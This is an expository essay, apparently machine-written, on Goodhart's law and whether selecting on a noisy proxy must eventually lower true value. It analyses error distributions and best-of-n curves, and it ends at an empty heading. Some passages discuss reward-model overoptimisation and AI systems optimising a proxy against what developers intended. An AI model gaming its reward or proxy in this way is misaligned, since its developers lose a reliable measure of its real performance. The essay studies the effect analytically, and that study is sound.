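# Selection on a Noisy Proxy as a Source of Rise-and-Fall Curves

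## The claim that selecting on an imperfect measure must eventually backfire

Selection on a proxy means choosing among candidates by a score used in place of the quality one wants. Universities admit students on exam results, investors pick funds on past returns, and engineers keep whichever version of a program does best on a test. The score is usually somewhat informative, so choosing by it usually beats choosing at random. But selecting very strongly on a score sometimes gives worse results than selecting on it moderately, and some writers hold that this must eventually happen with any imperfect score.

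Suppose a firm wants to hire one good programmer and gives every applicant a written test. The *true value* is how well an applicant would do the job over the next few years, which nobody can observe on the day of the test. The test score is the *proxy*. The *error* is the score minus the true value, with both on the same scale, so an applicant who would rate 70 in the job and scores 80 on the test has an error of plus 10. Error that is random and independent of the true value is usually called noise. The *baseline* is the average true value the firm would get by choosing an applicant at random. *Selection strength* is how heavily the firm relies on the test, and its simplest measure is the number of applicants from whom the firm takes the top scorer, with two being weak selection and two thousand being strong.

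Suppose half the applicants have a true value of 60 and the other half 80, so the baseline is 70, and the test adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. The possible scores are then 50, 70 and 90, and only applicants with a true value of 80 can score 90. If the firm hires the top scorer and breaks ties at random, the hire's true value averages 70 with one applicant, 73.75 with two and about 79.4 with ten. Adding more applicants brings the average closer to 80 but never past it, because no applicant has a true value above 80.

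The curve of the hire's average true value against the number of applicants may take any of three shapes. It may keep rising as the pool grows, even if the gains get smaller. It may rise and then flatten, as in the coin-toss example. Or it may rise to a peak and then decline (the *rise-and-fall curve*), so that a firm with two thousand applicants hires worse programmers than a firm with fifty. The decline may stop above the baseline, or it may go below it, in which case the firm would have done better drawing a name from the hat.

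A result can fall short of expectations without being part of a decline. The coin-toss firm hires someone with 90 on paper who turns out to be worth 80. A manager who expected a 90 will be disappointed, even though the firm has made the best hire available. This kind of disappointment can occur with any of the three shapes, so it doesn't show that the curve has turned down.

### Goodhart's law

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one way of totalling cash and deposits) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had targeted.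 At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart suggested as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He says it tends to hold because once the authorities set a target, the people they control have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet it. The authorities also want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or tolerate manipulation they have noticed.

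Later writers made the remark much more general. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called this one of the overriding laws of the age. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), produced the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits Hoskin as her starting point.

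Goodhart's version is about a statistical relationship that collapses, and Strathern's is about a measure that stops measuring well. Neither implies that the thing people wanted gets worse. If exam results no longer show which pupils understand the subject, the teaching may still be as good as before. The claim that true value must eventually decline is much stronger than either saying, so they don't support it.

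The best-known attempt to sort out the different failures is by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They build on an earlier post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which supplies the basketball examples below. There are four variants:

- *Regressional*: choosing for the proxy also means choosing for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6 feet 3.
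- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held in ordinary cases no longer does. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the goal does not follow because the link between them did not run that way. Taking up basketball will not make anyone taller.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy. Would-be professionals can lie about their height.

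### The argument in six premises

The argument that the rise-and-fall curve is universal starts from the regressional variant, the only one of the four that needs nothing more than an imperfect score. The version below combines parts from different writers.

1. Every usable proxy contains error.
2. Selecting on the proxy also selects for error.
3. So true value regresses toward the mean: candidates with extreme scores tend to have less extreme true values.
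4. So under strong enough selection true value declines.
5. Nothing in premises 1 to 4 depends on the domain.
6. So one formal cause, meaning one mathematical structure present in all these domains, lies behind all such curves, and Goodhart's law is one law.

If the argument works, a plant breeder, a hospital manager and an AI developer would all face the same curve for the same reason, and we could know this without studying any of their fields.

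Premise 1 is hard to doubt. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defends it systematically for machine learning. The paper divides a trained model's shortfall from the ideal into three parts, which arise because the model may be unable to represent the best solution, it learns from a finite sample, and training stops before reaching the optimum. None of these parts can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if all three are zero, which does not happen in practice. Even a perfectly trained model would leave a further gap, because the formal objective only approximates what the developer had in mind. Hiring tests have rough counterparts to most of these gaps.

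The premise needs a small correction, because the argument requires error that varies between candidates and can change their order. If a test overrates every applicant by exactly ten points, the top scorer is still the best applicant. Nearly every real score also has the kind of error that can change the ranking. But the premise doesn't specify whether that error is random or systematic, as when a test rewards fast typing, or how often very large errors occur, and much of the later argument depends on these details.

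When the error is noise, Premise 2 follows almost from arithmetic alone. A score is the sum of true value and error, so a high score is evidence that both are high. In the coin-toss firm, the average error over all applicants is zero, but everyone who scored 90 has an error of plus 10. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided". The premise can fail when the error depends on true value. If a test reports each applicant as halfway between their true value and the average of 70, an applicant whose true value is 80 scores 75 and one whose true value is 60 scores 65. The top scorer then has a negative error and is also the best applicant. Such cases are a reason to state the premise only for noise.

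With the same restriction, premise 3 is a long-established statistical result. The applicant who scored 90 is worth 80, which lies between the score and the baseline. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, connect regressional Goodhart to both regression toward the mean and the "optimizer's curse", the predictable disappointment from picking the option with the highest estimate. Estimates can be right on average across all options and still be too high for the option that wins. Their remedy is to discount each estimate toward typical values in proportion to how noisy it is. This removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily improve the choice, because the selector has no new information.

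Premise 4 is the first that clearly needs a proof. Premise 3 compares the winner's true value with the winner's own score, while premise 4 compares the winner of a large contest with the winner of a small one. As contests grow, the winner's true value can fall further behind the score and still rise, as it does when true value and noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped). *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a model like this. The real gain from picking the top scorer stays a fixed fraction of the gain in score, so the gain and the waste grow together. Manheim and Garrabrant also expect candidates above a high threshold to have higher true values than they otherwise would, and do not conclude that selection must eventually backfire. In his post, Garrabrant calls the regressional variant the most benign of the four and advises a selector who faces only that variant to keep choosing the highest score.

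The post contains a worked example of a rise followed by a fall, but the fall has a different source, a boundary on which combinations of true value and proxy are possible. In the example, the two follow a correlated two-dimensional bell curve, except that every point outside a large circle around the centre is discarded. Selecting the point with the highest proxy from a few draws tends to give a high true value too. With an enormous number of draws, the selected point will be at the very edge of the circle in the proxy's direction, where the true value is back at its average. Garrabrant classifies the example under the extremal variant.

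Maier and colleagues argue that under strong optimisation a regime in which true value falls as the proxy climbs, possibly without limit, "plausibly represents the default" for general-purpose AI. They reason that the favourable outcomes require narrow conditions on the error, that nobody has shown that real errors meet them, and that no one can locate the turning point in advance. This seems a reasonable argument for caution. It is weaker as an argument that the curve must fall, because what we don't know about the error leaves both results possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), though also concerned with catastrophic risk, rejects the general inference. It reads Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms as leaving open whether a given proxy becomes harmful or stronger optimisation reduces performance, since the outcome depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

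Premise 5 is true of the equation itself, which adds error to true value and doesn't refer to any particular domain. But the equation assumes that the candidates have fixed qualities and that selection only picks among them. The written test meets this assumption if applicants cannot prepare for it. Monetary targets did not meet it, since by Goodhart's own account both the regulated and the regulators changed what they were doing. Garrabrant's post also identifies the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind the original law. An argument that starts from noise may therefore not cover the law's original case. Applying the equation to a given domain requires evidence that the domain fits it.

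Premise 6 needs the most support. Even if premise 4 held without exception, it would establish only that noise is sufficient to produce a rise-and-fall curve, not that noise produced any particular curve, let alone all of them. Other processes can produce the same shape, as in the circle example. Demski and Garrabrant write that the four variants "work in very different ways" and tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn against assuming that a cure for some will cure the rest. John and colleagues, however, argue that a single mechanism unifies failures of this kind across very different systems. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what should count as a mechanism, or as one law. No calculation about test scores can settle the second part.

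## Why regression toward the mean alone does not make the curve fall

Premise 4 follows from premise 3 only if regression grows so fast that a higher score means a lower true value. This is easiest to check when true value and error are both Gaussian, because regression toward the mean then operates at every score and the algebra is short.

### The Gaussian case

Let V be an applicant's true value, e the error and S = V + e the score. Suppose V and e are independent Gaussians, the baseline is m, and the error averages zero. Write k for the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value:

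k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

Now take D = (V − m) − k(S − m), which is what remains of an applicant's true value after a straight-line prediction from the score. The covariance of D with S is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(e)), and the definition of k makes this zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so D averages zero at every score. Therefore

average of V given S = s  =  m + k(s − m)

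An applicant who scores 20 points above the baseline is worth, on average, 20k points more than the baseline. Regression toward the mean means that k is less than 1. True value would fall as the score rises only if k were negative, which is impossible because k is a ratio of variances. A very noisy test brings k close to zero, so the line is nearly flat and the firm gains almost nothing by testing, but it loses nothing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same formula and remark that noise of this kind cannot by itself explain the falling curves they measured. They also show that the formula holds approximately when true value is Gaussian and the error is not, provided the error stays within a narrow band.

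For example, set the baseline at 0 and both variances at 1, so k is one half and scores have a standard deviation of √2. The expected highest of n standard Gaussian draws has no simple formula, but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral that a computer can evaluate. The expected highest draw is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying by √2 gives the expected top score, and halving that gives the expected true value of the person who achieved it.

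| Applicants | Expected top score | Expected true value of the top scorer | Expected true value of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of every top score is error, and the amount of error more than doubles between the first row and the last, but the hire still gets better at each step. The gains shrink but stay positive. The first tenfold increase in applicants, from 1 to 10, adds about 1.1, and the next two add about 0.7 and 0.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that covers samples of up to a hundred million. By that approximation, the top scorer's expected true value in a sample of that size is about 4.

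This example shows that premise 4 does not follow from premises 1 to 3, because all three hold in it and the curve never turns down. The Gaussian case may still be an exception.

### What selection does to the error

Premise 2 holds far more widely than the Gaussian case. Take any error that has a finite mean and is independent of true value and from one applicant to the next. The winner's expected error is then at least the average error, and the proof takes two lines:

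1. Hold fixed everyone's true value and every error except one applicant's. That applicant wins exactly when their own error exceeds some threshold, and errors above a threshold average at least as much as errors in general.
2. This is true for every applicant and every threshold, so it remains true after averaging over all the ways the contest can go.

The inequality is strict if the error sometimes determines who wins. Selecting on a noisy proxy therefore selects for noise, and this part of the argument for a universal rise-and-fall curve is sound.

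But the score is the sum of true value and error, so the proof also works with the two exchanged. If all the errors and every true value except one applicant's are held fixed, that applicant wins exactly when their true value exceeds a threshold. So the winner's expected true value is at least the baseline. Choosing the top scorer is therefore never worse on average than drawing lots, for independent noise of any shape and any number of applicants.

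Neither version of the proof settles premise 4, because both compare the winner with an average applicant rather than with the winner of a smaller contest. A curve could still rise well above the baseline and then fall back toward it, as happens with some heavy-tailed errors.

### Errors for which a higher score is never bad news

The *calibration curve* gives the expected true value of a candidate at each level of the score. In the Gaussian case it is a straight line with slope k. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Whether or Where?*, a paper about choosing among a language model's answers. If the error is independent of true value and *log-concave*, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of true value. Log-concave means that the graph of the logarithm of the error's density never bends upward. For Gaussian error, this graph is an upside-down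 parabola. For Laplace error, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, it is two straight lines that meet at a peak.

The reason is easiest to see with two equally common kinds of applicant, worth 60 and 80. Someone who scores 90 is either worth 80 with an error of 10 or worth 60 with an error of 30. At a score of 95, the errors would be 15 and 35. Under log-concavity, adding five points to the larger error reduces its likelihood by at least as large a factor as adding five points to the smaller one. So the odds that the applicant is worth 80 either rise or stay the same.

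With Gaussian error of standard deviation 10, the odds in favour of the 80 are about 55 to 1 at a score of 90 and about 148 to 1 at a score of 95. With Laplace error of scale 10, they are about 7.4 to 1 at every score above 80, so the calibration curve levels off at about 77.6. Above 80, a higher score is evidence of neither a better nor a worse applicant.

The same comparison works for any pair of true values. When there are many possible values, a higher score either shifts probability from the lower value in each pair to the higher one or leaves it unchanged, so the average cannot fall. Gui and colleagues state the theorem for true values within a bounded range, but the pairwise argument requires only that the averages exist. For Gaussian error, they also show that the slope equals the variance of true value among candidates with that score, divided by the variance of the error. Since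 a variance can't be negative, the slope can't be either, even if the distribution of talent is badly skewed or has several peaks.

They also prove that, for any independent error that is not log-concave, some population with just two levels of true value has a calibration curve that falls somewhere. Log-concavity is therefore the exact condition for a curve that never falls, whatever the population. When the condition fails, the curve need not fall in every population.

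### From the calibration curve to the best-of-n curve

The calibration curve describes candidates with a given score, while the rise-and-fall curve describes the top scorer among n candidates, a procedure known as *best-of-n*. The link between them runs through ranks. Replace each score by its quantile u, the fraction of the population that scores lower, and let Q(u) be the expected true value at that quantile. A candidate at quantile u beats the n − 1 others with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true value of the winner is

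B(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

This is a weighted average of the calibration curve. With one candidate, the weights are equal and the result is the baseline. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the highest scores. With 10 candidates, the winner comes from the top tenth of the population about 65% of the time, and with 64, it comes from the top hundredth nearly half the time. The formula uses only ranks, so stretching or squeezing the score scale does not change the result.

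It may seem that averaging could produce a decline of its own, but it can't. Consider what one extra candidate does. The newcomer changes the outcome only by beating the current leader, and the selector then gains or loses whatever the calibration curve gains or loses between the leader's quantile and the newcomer's. Adding up these changes gives

B(n + 1) − B(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that all n existing candidates lie below quantile u and the newcomer lies above it, so it is never negative. If Q never falls, every contribution to the integral is zero or positive, so an extra candidate never lowers the expected true value of the winner. The best-of-n curve can therefore fall only if the calibration curve does.

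Gui and colleagues also show that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the calibration curve. It may have fewer, because averaging can smooth out a dip. A calibration curve that falls in the middle and then recovers may still give a best-of-n curve that rises throughout. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the top quantile, the best-of-n curve also has a single peak, at some finite number of candidates.

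Together, the two results show that when error is independent and log-concave, the calibration curve never falls, so the best-of-n curve never falls either, at any n and for any distribution of true value. The simulations in the same paper are consistent with this. Gui and colleagues drew true values from a uniform distribution, added noise at six levels of correlation between score and true value, and generated 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. With Gaussian noise, the winner's true value kept rising up to 512 candidates at every level. With Laplace noise, it flattened, and no setting showed a statistically supported downturn.

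So the Gaussian case is an instance of a more general result. Premise 4 requires more than the existence of error. The error must either be independent of true value but not log-concave, or depend on true value.

### Disappointment, weakening correlation and decline

Part of the appeal of premise 4 probably comes from two real effects that are easy to mistake for a decline in true value.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example of disappointment relative to the score without any fall in true value. A decision maker has three options, each worth exactly zero, and an unbiased estimate of each with standard Gaussian error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect the true value to fall short by 0.85. With ten such options, the expected shortfall would be 1.54. The disappointment grows with the number of options, but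 the true value of the choice stays at zero because every option is worth the same.

The correlation between score and true value also weakens among the selected. In the worked example with both variances equal to 1, it is 0.71 among all applicants, 0.38 within the top-scoring tenth, 0.30 within the top hundredth and 0.19 within the top millionth. The selected applicants' scores fall in a narrow band, but their true values at any given score vary as much as before, so the small remaining differences in score predict little of the variation in true value. The average true value of the selected still rises, from 1.24 in the top tenth to 1.88 in the top hundredth and 3.50 in the top millionth.

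El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how fast this happens for independent Gaussians. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true value. Among the top fraction α of scores, for very small α, the correlation is roughly

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α)))

As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and true value among the selected approaches zero, but extremely slowly. By this formula, the correlation is half as large among the top one in a trillion as among the top one in a thousand. Meanwhile, the average true value of the selected keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the score threshold.

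Even a correlation of zero does not necessarily make the curve fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a case where the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Past a certain threshold, the amount by which a selected score exceeds the threshold has the same distribution whatever the true value, so the correlation among the selected is zero. Raising the threshold further leaves their average true value unchanged.

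They call over-optimisation *weak* Goodhart when it is useless and *strong* Goodhart when it is harmful. Weak Goodhart covers different situations, since true value stops rising in the exponential case but not in the Gaussian case. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore introduce the term *benign* Goodhart for cases where the correlation vanishes while true value keeps rising toward its maximum. They find the same pattern when Gaussian error is correlated with true value, provided true value has the larger variance. Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law fits the benign case quite well, although a selector in that case should keep selecting.

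In a large pool, the top scorer is seldom the best candidate. In the worked example, the higher scorer of two applicants is the better one 75% of the time, but the chance that the top scorer is also the best applicant tends to zero as the pool grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that this happens at any correlation short of perfect, even though the average true value of the top scorer keeps increasing. Garrabrant's basketball example makes the same kind of comparison, between a random seven-footer and the best player, whom nobody could have found by measuring height. The seven-footer is still probably a better prospect than a randomly chosen man of average height.

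Premise 4 asserts specifically that true value declines, and detecting a decline requires measuring true value at two or more selection strengths. A university may find that exam marks hardly predict grades among the students it admitted, and that the students with the highest marks did less well than their marks suggested. Independent Gaussian noise would produce both findings, and in that case admitting students with lower marks would make the intake worse.

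## Which kinds of error make the curve fall

Error that is independent of true value but not log-concave can make the curve fall, but not below the baseline. Error that depends on true value can make the curve fall below the baseline.

### An example with Cauchy error

Suppose half of all applicants are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0, so the baseline is 0.5. The test adds error from a Cauchy distribution, whose density at x is 1/(π(1 + x²)). This density is bell-shaped, but its tails thin out so slowly that the distribution has no mean or variance. An error larger than 10 in either direction occurs about once in 16 tests, and one larger than 1,000 about once in 1,600.

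A good applicant who scores p has an error of p − 1, and a bad applicant who scores p has an error of p. Since the two groups are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the applicant is good = (1 + p²) / (1 + p² + 1 + (p − 1)²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p² = p + 1, so the chance peaks at a score of about 1.62. The table compares this chance with the chance under Gaussian error (standard deviation 1) and Laplace error (scale 1).

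| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.505 |

The three tests are almost equally informative at a score of 1.62, but not at extreme scores. To score 100, a good applicant needs an error of 99 and a bad one an error of 100. Under Cauchy error, 99 is only 2% more likely than 100, so the score barely helps distinguish good applicants from bad ones. Under Gaussian error, 99 is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as 100, so the applicant is almost certainly good.

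Applying the formula for B(n) to the Cauchy column gives a rise-and-fall curve. The probability that the top scorer is good is 0.57 with two applicants, peaks at 0.63 with five, and falls to about 0.52 with a hundred.

The firm could avoid the decline without a better test, because the decline comes from hiring the applicant with the highest raw score. If the firm knew that the error was Cauchy, it could instead hire the applicant most likely to be good, usually someone with a score near 1.62, and extra applicants would then never hurt. But this requires knowing how the error behaves at extreme scores, where there is little data.

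Bayesian statisticians have long known the principle behind the example. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) with working out when a conflict between an observation and prior expectations should lead to rejecting one of them. If measurement errors have much heavier tails than the quantity being measured, an extreme reading is probably a bad one, and a sensible statistician discards it. A selector who takes the top scorer instead favors extreme high readings.

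### Three kinds of tail

Gui and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all three columns of the table. It assumes that the error is independent and that true value stays within a bounded range. What matters is how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the upper tail. If λ is the limiting steepness, then an extreme error becomes less likely by a factor of about e^λ for each extra unit of size. As the score grows, the expected true value behaves in one of three ways:

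- If λ is infinite, as with Gaussian error, it approaches the top of the range.
- If λ is positive but finite, as with Laplace or logistic error, it approaches a plateau between the baseline and the top.
- If λ is zero, as with Cauchy, power-law or log-normal error, it returns to the baseline.

The best-of-n curve has the same limits. When λ is zero, it must also rise first, because with independent error the top scorer is strictly better than average whenever true value sometimes decides who wins. So independent error of this kind and bounded true value always produce a curve that rises above the baseline and eventually returns to it. Premise 4 of the argument for universality is correct for this class of errors.

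When the noise follows a Student-t distribution, heavier tails make the curve peak at fewer candidates. The distribution is the Cauchy at one degree of freedom and approaches the Gaussian as the degrees of freedom increase. For true values of 0 and 1, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the noise lowers these peaks but hardly changes the number of candidates at which they occur.

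Lighter tails also slow the curve's return to the baseline. Far past the peak, the advantage over the baseline shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Increasing the number of candidates tenfold cuts the remaining advantage by 90% with Cauchy error, by a little more than half with three degrees of freedom, and by only about 7% with thirty.

The simulations in the same paper fit this account. Gaussian and Laplace noise never produced a supported downturn in these runs, but Student-t noise with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six levels of correlation between score and true value. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 candidates, the largest number tested. The theorem implies that this curve also falls, but far beyond that number. A more accurate score delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom,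 raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

Gui and colleagues also show that if any fixed share of the errors, however small, comes from a power-law distribution, the whole curve eventually returns to the baseline. Suppose a test has Gaussian error except that one script in 100,000 has a gross marking mistake whose size follows a power law. With enough applicants, nearly all of the very highest scores will result from these mistakes. Few real procedures are free of gross mistakes, so a defender of premise 4 could argue that perhaps every real curve eventually falls.

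The predicted fall would be hard to disprove by observation. With 1,000 applicants, the contaminated curve differs from the Gaussian one by at most 1% of the range of true value, too little for a firm to see in its records. For the same reason, no curve measured up to some number of candidates can rule out a fall at a larger number. But real pools are finite, and a test marked out of 100 cannot produce an error of 1,000, so the theorem's limit may never apply. A fall that would appear only with a billion applicants also doesn't explain one observed with fifty.

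### A temporary fall without heavy tails

Independent error can fail to be log-concave without having heavy tails, for instance when it takes only a few widely separated values. Suppose one applicant in ten, good or bad, has seen the questions in advance and gains 3 points, and the test is otherwise exact. Good applicants again have a true value of 1 and bad ones 0. The possible scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Applicants who score 1 are good, those who score 3 are bad, and those who score 4 are good.

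With n applicants, the top scorer is good with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ + 0.90ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ

This is 0.50 with one applicant, 0.80 with four and 0.74 with thirteen. It then climbs to 0.93 with fifty and approaches 1 as the pool grows. In a pool of thirteen, there is a fair chance that a bad applicant has seen the questions and no good applicant has. At least one good applicant has usually seen them too when the pool is fifty.

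So a firm that compared pools of four and thirteen applicants would see a real decline caused only by independent error. The firm would be wrong to conclude that further selection must keep making things worse. The effect at a given pool size depends on the shape of the error near the winning scores, while the tail theorems describe only very large pools.

### When true value also has a heavy tail

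Many quantities that people select for, such as a company's earnings or a paper's citations, have no obvious upper limit. If extreme true values are common enough, an extreme score is again good evidence of a high true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare the two cases using power laws, in which the density at x falls as x^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. They begin with power-law error and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of those above it first increases and then falls back to the baseline. While the average is falling, higher scores among the selected tend to go with lower true values.

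This happens because, under a power law, the higher the threshold an error has to clear, the more it exceeds that threshold on average when it does. Suppose β = 3.5 and the threshold score is 10. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach the threshold, and those that do score about 16.7 on average. A candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those that reach the threshold average 16. So among the selected candidates, the worse ones have higher scores on average.

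El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that under heavy-tailed error it may be unwise to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is almost half. This limit looks too strict as a general rule. At a correlation of 0.95, it would stop a selector at about the top third, but in the simulations by Gui and colleagues with 2.5 degrees of freedom, the curve kept rising up to 32 candidates, where the winner typically comes from the top 3%.

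When true value also follows a power law, the result depends on how heavy its tail is relative to the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the selected candidates approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. If the error has a much heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, although this may take extreme selection. In their numerical example, with a very accurate proxy and exponents of 3.5 for the error and 7 for true value, the harmful effect appears only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million.

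They could not solve the case of log-normal error, whose logarithm is Gaussian. Their calculations suggested that true value rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they were unsure of the numerical accuracy. The later theorem by Gui and colleagues shows that this curve ends at the baseline. It also makes a second rise unlikely, because the log-normal density is log-concave up to a certain size of error and log-convex beyond it.

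Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about independent error that does not require a bounded true value. It has three conditions. True value must have a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, which means roughly that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. And the tail of the error must be heavier than the tail of true value by more than a linear factor, so that for some p > 1

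tᵖ · P(true value > t) / P(error > t) → 0 as t grows

Under these conditions, the average true value of candidates who score at least t tends to the baseline. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though the selected candidates are no worse on average than candidates chosen at random.

An example shows why the error's tail must be heavier than the true value's by more than a linear factor for the curve to fall. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is t⁻² and the chance that true value exceeds t is t⁻²·⁵, so the error has the heavier tail. Among candidates who score above 10,000, about 99% have high scores because of error and about 1% because of true value. Each candidate in that 1% has a true value of at least 10,000, so together they add at least about 100 to the average true value of those selected. At a threshold of 1,000,000, such candidates make up only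 0.1% of those selected but add about 1,000. The average therefore grows without limit as the threshold rises, even though almost every selected candidate has a true value far below their score.

A companion theorem covers errors with light tails. Suppose the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, tends to zero as t grows, and true value has no upper limit. Then the average true value of the selected items grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. This theorem also describes only the end of the curve, which can still dip earlier if the error is distributed unevenly enough.

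Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two openly available reward models were consistent with light tails. They also say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and neither theorem applies without it.

### When bad candidates have more variable scores

In a real test, strong applicants may well answer steadily, while weak ones guess and sometimes get lucky. When error depends on ability in this way, even Gaussian error can push the curve below the baseline, which it doesn't do when it is independent of ability.

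Gui and colleagues consider error that is Gaussian with a mean of zero at every level of true value, but has a spread that varies with the level. They assume that true value is bounded and that the spread is largest at a single level. As a candidate's score grows, its expected true value approaches that level, wherever it lies. If the worst candidates have the noisiest scores, very strong selection therefore ends up choosing them.

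The proof uses the fact that the log-likelihood of a Gaussian error of size s with standard deviation σ contains the term −s²/(2σ²). A difference in spread therefore changes the log-likelihood by an amount that grows as s², while a difference in true value with equal spread changes it by an amount that grows only as s. At a high enough score, even a slight difference in spread outweighs any difference in true value.

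Proportional error, where a valuation is typically wrong by some percentage, is largest for the projects with the largest gains or losses. If true values run from −2 to +1, the projects worth −2 have the largest errors and eventually receive the highest valuations. If true values instead run from −1 to +1, the errors are equally large at both ends, so the difference in true value decides the ranking and the best projects receive the highest valuations. Error that grows with the stakes therefore causes the reversal only if the worst candidates have the largest errors.

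Gui and colleagues also simulated error whose spread shrinks steadily as true value rises. Four of the six levels of correlation showed a supported downturn within 512 candidates. At a correlation of 0.5, true value peaked at four candidates and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations. The best possible candidate was 1.73 standard deviations above the baseline, so the curve must have ended below the baseline. At a correlation of 0.8, where the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, the curve still peaked at 32 candidates and then fell by 0.6. When the spread instead grew with true value, the curve was highest at 512 candidates in every run.

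Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the two-level version of this problem, in which every answer is either right or wrong. A reward model scores a language model's answers for best-of-n selection. Suppose the scores of right answers are Gaussian with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.

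Going from one answer to two raises accuracy if μ₁ is larger than μ₀, because a right answer then outscores a wrong one more often than not. With very many answers, the top-scoring one almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. So the curve rises and then falls toward 0 when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. If both conditions are reversed, the curve falls first and then rises toward 1.

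The highest of n Gaussian scores lies at roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for right and wrong answers gives the crossover scale

n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) )

With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 259 when they differ by 0.3. When they differ by 0.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is more answers than anyone will ever draw. A small change in the reward model can therefore turn an early fall into one that is never observed.

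The formula gives the number of answers at which the best wrong answer scores about as high as the best right one. Yano and colleagues describe this as a leading-order estimate of the optimum, and it matched the optimum well in their simulations. But the two can be far apart. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, with mean scores of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, respectively. Numerical integration shows that the chance of selecting a right answer peaks at about 71%, near 15 answers. The formula gives n* = 259, where the chance is still about 64%. It falls to the 50% baseline somewhere between 3,000 and 4,000 answers.

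### More accurate scores for the best candidates

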